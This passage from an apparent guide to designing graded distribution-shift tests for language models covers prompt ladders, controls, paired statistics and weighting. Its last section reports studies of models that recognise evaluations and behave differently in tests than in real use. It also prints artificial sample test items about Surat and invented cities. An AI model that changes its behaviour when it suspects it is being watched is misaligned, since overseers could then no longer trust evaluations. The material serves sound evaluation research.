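| T2 | About 2.5 times | The clean prompt, recut | India |
| T3 | Single characters | The clean prompt, recut | India |
| S1 | Improbable place | The clerk works on a roller coaster | India |
| S2 | Impossible place | The clerk works on the surface of the Sun | India |
| S3 | Inconceivable place | The clerk works inside a square root | India |
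| F1 | Less common city | The clean prompt with Biratnagar | Nepal |
| F2 | Rare city | The clean prompt with Dharān | Nepal |
| F3 | Invented city | The clean prompt with Norminsk | Abstention |
| T2 + S2 | Hybrid | The Sun prompt, recut | India |
| T2 + F3 | Hybrid | The Norminsk prompt, recut | Abstention |
| S2 + F3 | Hybrid | The Sun prompt with Norminsk | Abstention |
| Far end | No recoverable task | Vop drel ziqua mun tesk orrib… | None |

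Each base item has 13 prompts: one clean version, nine versions on the three ladders, and three hybrids. The 200 base items therefore give 2,600 prompts. Adding 200 meaningless strings, each as long as one of the clean prompts, brings the total to 2,800. Running each prompt ten times produces 28,000 replies.

The hybrids reuse levels that are already on the ladders. For T2 + S2, the set also contains the clean prompt, T2 alone and S2 alone, so the tester can calculate the interaction without writing more prompts. The same is true of the other two pairs. Using T2 and S2 instead of the top levels reduces the risk of a floor effect. The design doesn't combine all three shifts, but the tester could add that combination with another 200 prompts.

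The factual ladder needs more care than the other two. T1 to T3 and S1 to S3 keep the same question as the clean prompt, but F1 and F2 change the city, so part of any change in accuracy comes from the particular names. Corpus counts should confirm that Biratnagar is less common than Surat and that Dharān is rarer still. Dharān would also need checking in a real test, because its name is one letter away from Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. At F3 the correct response changes to abstention, so the curve for this ladder should show right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

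Two hundred base items give moderate precision. If the model answers 80% of the items at a level correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the 95% margin is about 5.5 points either way. With 40 base items, the margin would be more than 12 points, wider than many of the drops a ladder is meant to detect. Running the same prompts more times does not make up for having few items, because it only reduces the randomness within each item.

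It also helps to write roughly 30 spare base items to try out the settings. The tester can use them to check whether the levels overlap and whether accuracy on any ladder falls to chance at the first step, then finalize the settings and run the 200 main items once. If the tester adjusted the levels after seeing scores on the main set, they could choose the shape of the curves.

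## Ruling out other causes and reading the results

A drop in accuracy between a base item and its shifted version is evidence about distribution shift only if the two versions don't differ in any other way that affects the answer, and they often do. The table lists the main alternative explanations and a check for each.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce the drop | Check |
|---|---|---|
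| Length | A story adds 25 words to the question | Add an ordinary story of the same length to the control |
| Difficulty | The shifted version needs an extra step of reasoning | Vary difficulty separately from familiarity |
| Damage | A typo turns "Surat" into a name that fits no city | Have people answer the shifted item |
| Grading | The grader rejects "It's in Gujarat, India" | Reread a sample of replies at every level |
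| Lucky selection | The base items did unusually well in the selection runs | Run the unshifted items again |
| Memorised wording | The model learned a published question by heart | Write new questions, or use a plain paraphrase as the control |
| Suspicion of a test | The model responds to what it thinks the tester wants | Count how often it mentions a test at each level |

Grading, selection and memorisation mostly affect which base items are chosen and how they are scored. The other four can increase with the shift along a ladder, so they are harder to separate from it.

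### Length

Nearly every edit changes a prompt's length, and a difference in length can make a poor measure of unfamiliarity look like a good one. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) tested scores that flag anomalous texts using the activations of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. Each data set paired a normal reference class with an anomalous class, such as ordinary text messages with spam. Saghir grouped the texts into bands by token count, then drew equal numbers of normal and anomalous texts from each band. The table gives AUROC before and after this matching.

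| Score | Spam | Jailbreaks | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H (spread and drift of the activations) | 0.919 → 0.530 | 0.836 → 0.455 | 0.551 → 0.514 |
| CED-1C (distances to reference and auxiliary texts) | 0.890 → 0.828 | 0.839 → 0.626 | 0.561 → 0.573 |
| Input-TV (variation in distance between layers) | 0.528 → 0.805 | 0.300 → 0.533 | 0.395 → 0.415 |
| Trajectory radius (distance of nine summary features) | 0.828 → 0.848 | 0.765 → 0.850 | 0.379 → 0.395 |

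Input-D²H looked like the best spam detector before length matching but was little better than guessing afterwards. Input-TV rose from near chance to 0.805 after matching, so a tester who ignored length could have kept Input-D²H and discarded Input-TV.

Matching by length also changes which texts are compared. For trajectory radius, matching left only 30% of the spam data set. The matched figures therefore apply only to messages of lengths found in both classes, and part of the change in AUROC may come from dropping the others.

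A tester who writes the items can avoid this loss by giving the post office story as many tokens as the Sun story. It is also worth calculating how well length alone separates two levels. If length separates them with an AUROC of 0.9, any measure that rises with length will seem to put the levels in the right order.

### When a distance score ranks items backwards

Length did not explain all of the bad results. Trajectory radius had an AUROC of 0.444 on new hate speech data after matching, 0.467 on toxic comments from a news comment platform, and 0.435 on ironic tweets. All three are below 0.5, so the score tended to rank the anomalous texts as more normal than the normal ones. But the nine features did contain useful information. A simple classifier trained on them with labelled examples of both classes reached 0.644 on the hate speech and 0.614 on the irony.

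The reason is that a group's average position and its spread both affect how far its members lie from the reference:

mean squared distance from the reference = (distance from the reference to the group's centre)² + spread around the group's own centre

Suppose each text is a point on a line and the reference is at 0. Four normal texts lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4, and four anomalous texts at 1, 1, 3 and 3. The centre of the normal group is at 0 and its mean squared distance from the reference is 10, all of it from spread. The centre of the anomalous group is at 2, which is farther from the reference, but its mean squared distance is only 5 (4 from the position of its centre and 1 from spread). An anomalous text is farther from 0 than a normal one in only 4 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25.

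In Saghir's data, the anomalous groups that were ranked backwards also had more distant centres and less spread. To test the effect of spread, Saghir moved the anomalous points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. The AUROC for hate speech rose from 0.444 to 0.545, but for spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the wide spread of the spam messages had been raising the score. Equalising the spread therefore doesn't always help, and it requires knowing beforehand which texts are anomalous.

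Backward rankings may be fairly uncommon. In ten other evaluations, Saghir found five scores clearly above chance, five inconclusive and none clearly reversed. But a graded test set is at particular risk because its shifted items often come from a single template. Two hundred stories about a clerk on the Sun are very similar, so their activations may form a tight cluster. If the reference is a varied sample of user prompts, a distance score could rank the Sun stories as more ordinary than many of those prompts.

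Anyone who plans to use such a score should first check that it ranks spare items with a known shift in the right direction. Reversing the score after seeing the results would turn 0.444 into 0.556, but this is unfair because it uses the labels that the score was supposed to predict.

### Difficulty

Unfamiliar items are often harder as well, and accuracy alone cannot show which property caused a failure. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, provide a good example of how easily the two become confused. They studied the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a model computes its next token. The state is sparse if a few of its numbers are large and the rest are close to zero. They made tasks harder in four ways:

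- Maths problems ranged over five levels, from basic arithmetic to advanced competition problems.

- Exam questions had 10, 15 or 20 answer options.

- A passage in the prompt contradicted what the model had learned in training.

- The text around a question grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

The last hidden state became sparser in all four cases. Jin and colleagues first described these inputs as more out-of-distribution. The latest version of the paper calls them harder, but still treats difficulty as a measure of distribution shift.

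"Harder" is a better description than "out of distribution", because the experiments do not separate difficulty from rarity. Competition maths problems are difficult but common on the web. A question with 20 options is rarer than one with 10, but it is also harder, and the chance of guessing the answer falls from 10% to 5%. Either difficulty or rarity could therefore make the states sparser.

Jin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on facts about an artificial network of entities, which let them control what was familiar to the models. At one point in its training, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, got 78% of memorised facts right, 57% of new deductions of a familiar kind and 37% of unfamiliar ones. The largest tenth of the numbers in its last hidden state held 46.4%, 46.7% and 47.0% of the state's total energy, a measure of its size, on these three tasks respectively.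 The states therefore became sparser as the tasks became less familiar, but this share rose by less than one percentage point, and the smaller models showed no clear trend. The unfamiliar deductions were again the hardest, so this experiment, like the others, doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

Separating the two properties takes at least four versions of an item:

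| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | A clerk works in a post office. In which country is the city of Surat? | A clerk works in a post office. What is the capital of the country that Surat is in? |
| Unusual story | A clerk works on the surface of the Sun. In which country is the city of Surat? | A clerk works on the surface of the Sun. What is the capital of the country that Surat is in? |

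If accuracy falls from the left column to the right but not from the top row to the bottom, the model is sensitive to the extra step, not the setting. The same comparison works for sparsity. The tester should define difficulty by the number of steps or by how well people do, not by the model's accuracy.

Another reason not to treat sparsity as a general sign of unfamiliar input is that *At the Edge of Understanding* found seemingly the opposite result: typos increased the number of active features in a small model. Both findings can be correct because the studies measured different things. Jin and colleagues measured the raw numbers in the last layer, while the typo study counted the features a sparse autoencoder found in the activations. A state can have a few dominant numbers and still take many features to describe. The inputs also differed, since hard maths problems written cleanly are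 unlike easy stories with typos.

### Damaged items

If a shift has made a question unanswerable, a wrong reply is not evidence about the model. It therefore makes sense to have people answer the misspelled and factual items too, as with semantic shifts. Recut text does not need this check.

People answering the questions about rare cities need an atlas. Most would not know where Dharān is, so without one a readable question would look damaged. For invented cities, which no atlas lists, the tester can instead ask people to write down what the question asks for and which name it contains.

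Requiring everyone to answer correctly is too strict, because people make mistakes. Suppose each person answers an intact item correctly 95% of the time and a damaged one 40% of the time. If three people must all answer correctly, the tester discards 14% of the intact items (1 − 0.95³). Asking five people and requiring at least four correct answers keeps about 98% of the intact items and only 9% of the damaged ones.

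People should check the items before the model runs, or at least without knowing how it did. Someone who knows that the model failed an item will probably look harder for a fault in it. When an item fails the check, the tester should either rewrite it or remove the base item along with all its versions. If the tester removed only the damaged version, the levels would no longer cover the same cities.

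### Paired differences

Each shifted item has a control with the same city and the same answer (except on the factual ladder), so the analysis should compare them in pairs. For item i, let dᵢ be the share of correct runs on the shifted version minus the share on the control. The effect of the shift is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of items. For the semantic ladder, the control is the post office story.

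Suppose a tester runs 200 items once in each version and gets these results:

| | Shifted version right | Shifted version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Control right | 140 | 40 |
| Control wrong | 10 | 10 |

The shift turned 20% of the items from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, from 90% to 75%. Each item's change in score is −1, 0 or 1. The mean square of these changes is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and subtracting the square of their mean gives a variance of 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275. With 200 items, the standard error is √(0.2275/200) = 0.034, or 3.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from −21.6 to −8.4 points.

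If the tester had treated the 90% and 75% as scores on separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been 3.7 points. Pairing reduces it only modestly here because many answers changed in both directions. If 15% of items had gone from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, accuracy would have fallen by the same 15 points, but the paired standard error would have been only 2.5 points.

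The ten items that went from wrong to right don't show that the shift helped, because some answers change between runs even when the prompt stays the same. Running the control twice shows how often this happens. If about 5% of items go from wrong to right between those two runs, the ten improvements are probably noise. Averaging ten runs per version reduces this noise. Each dᵢ can then take fractional values between −1 and 1, but the standard error formula stays the same.

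The formula also assumes independent items. Two hundred questions about cities in 20 countries are not fully independent, because a model that confuses one country with its neighbour may get all ten of that country's cities wrong. For equal groups of m items, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation between differences within a group. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the standard error rises from 3.4 to about 4.6 points. It is better to spread the questions over many countries and, on the semantic ladder, over many stories.

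### Curves and intervals

The profile of separate curves should show the mean difference at every level with its interval. Comparing neighbouring levels requires another paired calculation, because two levels can differ even when their intervals overlap. Suppose the change is −10 points at T2, with an interval from −16 to −4, and −17 points at T3, with an interval from −24 to −10. These intervals overlap considerably, but if 9% of the items went from right to wrong between T2 and T3 and 2% went from wrong to right, the direct difference is −7 points, with an interval from −11.5 to −2.5, so accuracy probably fell between the two levels.

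The shape of a curve is harder to interpret than its direction. A sharp drop between S1 and S2 isn't enough to show a threshold in the model, because the difference in meaning between a roller coaster and the Sun has no natural unit. Adding a level between S1 and S2 could turn the same drop into a gentle slope. Showing a threshold requires several closely spaced levels and a control setting with meaningful units, such as the length ratio.

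The more levels a test has, the more likely one of them is to show a spurious effect. The 2,800-prompt design has nine shifted levels and three hybrids. If none of the 12 shifts had an effect and the results were independent, the chance that at least one 95% interval would exclude zero would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 12. In the worked case, this widens the interval to between −24.7 and −5.3 points, which still excludes zero. Alternatively, the tester can name one or two main comparisons before running the test and treat the others as exploratory. An interaction also needs its own interval.

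A result close to zero needs an interval just as much as a large drop does. If 4% of the items go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by −1 point, with an interval from −4.7 to +2.7. The tester can then say that a loss of more than 5 points is unlikely, but not that the shift has no effect. With 40 items and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −9 to +7, and the tester could no longer say that a loss of more than 5 points is unlikely.

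### What each pattern supports

The table lists some common patterns, assuming the tester has made the checks above and the intervals are narrow enough to support each comparison.

| Result | What the tester can conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls when the same string is in single characters | The model's answers depend on how the text is cut into tokens | The model lacks the facts or cannot reason |
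| The Sun story lowers accuracy more than the post office story does | The unusual setting has an effect beyond length | The model misunderstood the story, since it may have treated it as fiction |
| Both stories lower accuracy by the same amount | Extra text lowers accuracy | Unusual meaning lowers accuracy |
| The model names a country for most invented cities | It gives guesses as answers to this kind of question | It reasons badly, or would say that the cities exist |
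| The model abstains equally often on invented and rare real cities | It tends to abstain on unfamiliar names | It can tell invented cities from real ones |
| One model loses more than another at T2 | It is more sensitive to this way of cutting the text | It is more sensitive to semantic or factual shifts |
| No level on a ladder shows a clear loss | Losses beyond the lower end of each interval are unlikely at these levels | The model is robust to stronger shifts, or to shifts of other kinds |

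If accuracy falls by a similar amount on every ladder, the model may have a general weakness with unusual prompts, but the grader could also be rejecting the longer, more hesitant replies that these prompts tend to produce. Rereading 50 replies from each level would usually settle the question.

### From test results to real use

Even a clean result covers only the shifts the tester chose to build. Older research is mixed on whether performance on such shifts predicts behaviour with real users.

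Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built a benchmark called BOSS with five language tasks, each of which has one familiar data set and three unfamiliar ones. They fine-tuned small models on the familiar data, varying the model size, the number of examples, the length of training and the number of adjustable parameters. They then compared scores on the two kinds of data and found three patterns:

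- In most cases, the unfamiliar score rose in a straight line with the familiar one, but more slowly, so better models had a larger gap between the two.

- For questions whose answers are passages from a text, the unfamiliar score rose slowly at first and then faster after a turning point.

- In at least one pair of data sets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the unfamiliar score first fell as the familiar one rose, then recovered, which gives a V-shaped curve.

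The straight-line pattern is encouraging because a test on familiar data can often rank models correctly for unfamiliar data. The V shape is a weak counterexample because, in the example Yuan and colleagues plot, accuracy on the unfamiliar data stayed between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

Their figures also show how much the choice of test data affects the apparent size of the problem. The table gives the accuracy of T5-large after training on Amazon product reviews to classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the two data sets, multiplied by 100.

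| Test data | Similarity to Amazon reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 90.9% |
| Other product reviews (DSC) | 86.0 | 95.6% |
| Sentences written to be difficult (DynaSent) | 57.3 | 47.4% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 49.2 | 89.3% |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 36.7 | 92.7% |
| Film reviews (SST) | 33.7 | 75.2% |
| Tweets (SemEval) | 24.7 | 49.9% |

The model averaged 57.5% on the three datasets BOSS uses (DynaSent, SST and SemEval) and 92.5% on the three it leaves out. Two of the excluded datasets, DSC and IMDb, are also easier because they have no neutral texts. Yuan and colleagues preferred data that caused large drops so that the benchmark would stay difficult for longer. This makes BOSS useful for comparing models but a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model loses under a typical shift. A tester who keeps only the stories that a model gets wrong creates the same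 bias.

Similarity also predicted accuracy poorly. The model did almost twice as well on IMDb as on DynaSent, even though DynaSent was more similar to the training data. LENS, the WildChat study, likewise found that the measured size of a shift between groups of users did not predict its effect well. So knowing how far real prompts lie from the reference is not enough to estimate the expected loss from a ladder.

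### Correcting for a different mix of prompts

Importance weighting is a standard method for predicting a model's performance in use. It gives more weight to the kinds of prompts that are more common among users than in the test sample. Suppose half the prompts in a graded sample are short and half are long, and a model gets 10% of the short ones and 30% of the long ones wrong. Its error rate on the sample is 20%. If 80% of users' prompts are short, each short prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each long one 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted estimate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 30% = 14%.

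The estimate is right only if short prompts in the sample are as difficult as short prompts from users, and the same is true of long prompts. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study what happens when such an assumption fails. They divide a shift into an observed part, which the model's numerical representation of the text captures, and an unobserved part. The unobserved part can involve facts outside the text, such as who wrote it, or details of the text that the representation loses. Weighting corrects only for the observed part.

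The size of the remaining error is unknown, but Lin and colleagues derive a limit on it:

| estimated loss − true loss | ≤ ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

A tester can calculate two of these quantities from the data:

- σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the observed variables.

- ν is the square root of the average squared weight. It is 1 if the weights are all equal and grows as they become more uneven.

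The other three describe the omitted variables, so the tester has to assume values for them:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables would explain.

- C_D² is the proportion by which they would increase the average squared weight.

- ρ describes how closely the two effects go together, and is at most 1.

In the example, σ is 0.39 and ν is 1.17. Suppose the omitted variables explain 9% of the remaining variation and increase the average squared weight by 9%, so that C_Y and C_D are both 0.3. With ρ at its maximum, the limit is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.39 × 1.17 = 0.04, so the worst case for the 14% estimate is about 18%. If both percentages are 25% instead, C_Y and C_D are 0.5 and the worst case is about 25%, which is higher than the error rate before weighting.

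The bound therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody can measure directly. Lin and colleagues suggest choosing them by comparison with observed variables, for example by assuming that no omitted variable matters more than prompt length. A tester who can grade some prompts from real users can also run the calculation in reverse, to find how strong the omitted variables would have to be to explain the gap between the estimate and the actual result. Lin and colleagues report that a model trained to minimise the worst case performed better on new data than one trained with standard weighting.

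This approach can't produce a forecast from the results of the Surat ladders because it requires overlap, meaning that any prompt users might write must have some chance of appearing in the test data. A set of questions about cities can't contain a request to repair a spreadsheet, and no finite weight can correct for that. The bounds suit a graded sample of real prompts.

A tester can check a single kind of shift more simply. For typos, they can take 200 real prompts that contain them, have a person correct the spelling, and measure the paired difference in performance between the two versions. If real typos lower performance about as much as artificial typos at a similar rate, the token-level ladder is probably a fair guide to the effect of real typos on that model. Real prompts about obscure places could be used to check the factual ladder in a similar way. The inconceivable end of the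 semantic ladder is harder to check because few users write about impossible scenarios, such as a clerk inside a square root.

### Prompts that look like tests

Because of that scarcity, a model may also recognise a strange prompt as part of a test and respond differently. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test.

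A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in an OpenAI safety test and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

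Success seems to depend heavily on what objective a model infers for the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. This is only a correlation, since the cases in which models infer the wrong objective may be harder for other reasons. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which telling models that they were in a test made no significant difference, while telling them the right objective raised their success substantially and telling them the wrong one lowered it substantially.

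The test was still useful for comparing models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that a test's ranking of models can hold in real use even when its scores are badly off, but the evidence is modest because it covers only six models and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

In a graded test set, a model's suspicion that it is being tested is less harmful if it stays constant than if it grows along a ladder. If the model suspects a test equally often on the post office story and the Sun story, much of the effect may cancel in the paired difference. If it suspects a test on 20% of the post office stories and 80% of the Sun stories, the difference includes the effect of that suspicion, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. A model that takes the Sun story for a trick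 question might reject the obvious answer, "India", while one that suspects a trick in the Norminsk question might abstain when it would otherwise have guessed.

If the model's reasoning is visible, the tester can count how often it mentions a test at each level and report the counts beside the accuracy curve. A low count is weak evidence that suspicion of a test played no part, because a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. The tester can learn more by stating the purpose in both the control and the shifted version, much like the real-world geography instruction for semantic items, and checking whether the paired difference shrinks. This suits the Surat items but not Norminsk, because explaining that some cities are invented would give away the correct response. For invented cities, a more natural setting is safer, such as a customer asking how much it costs to send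 a parcel to Norminsk, with the same request about Dharān as the control.
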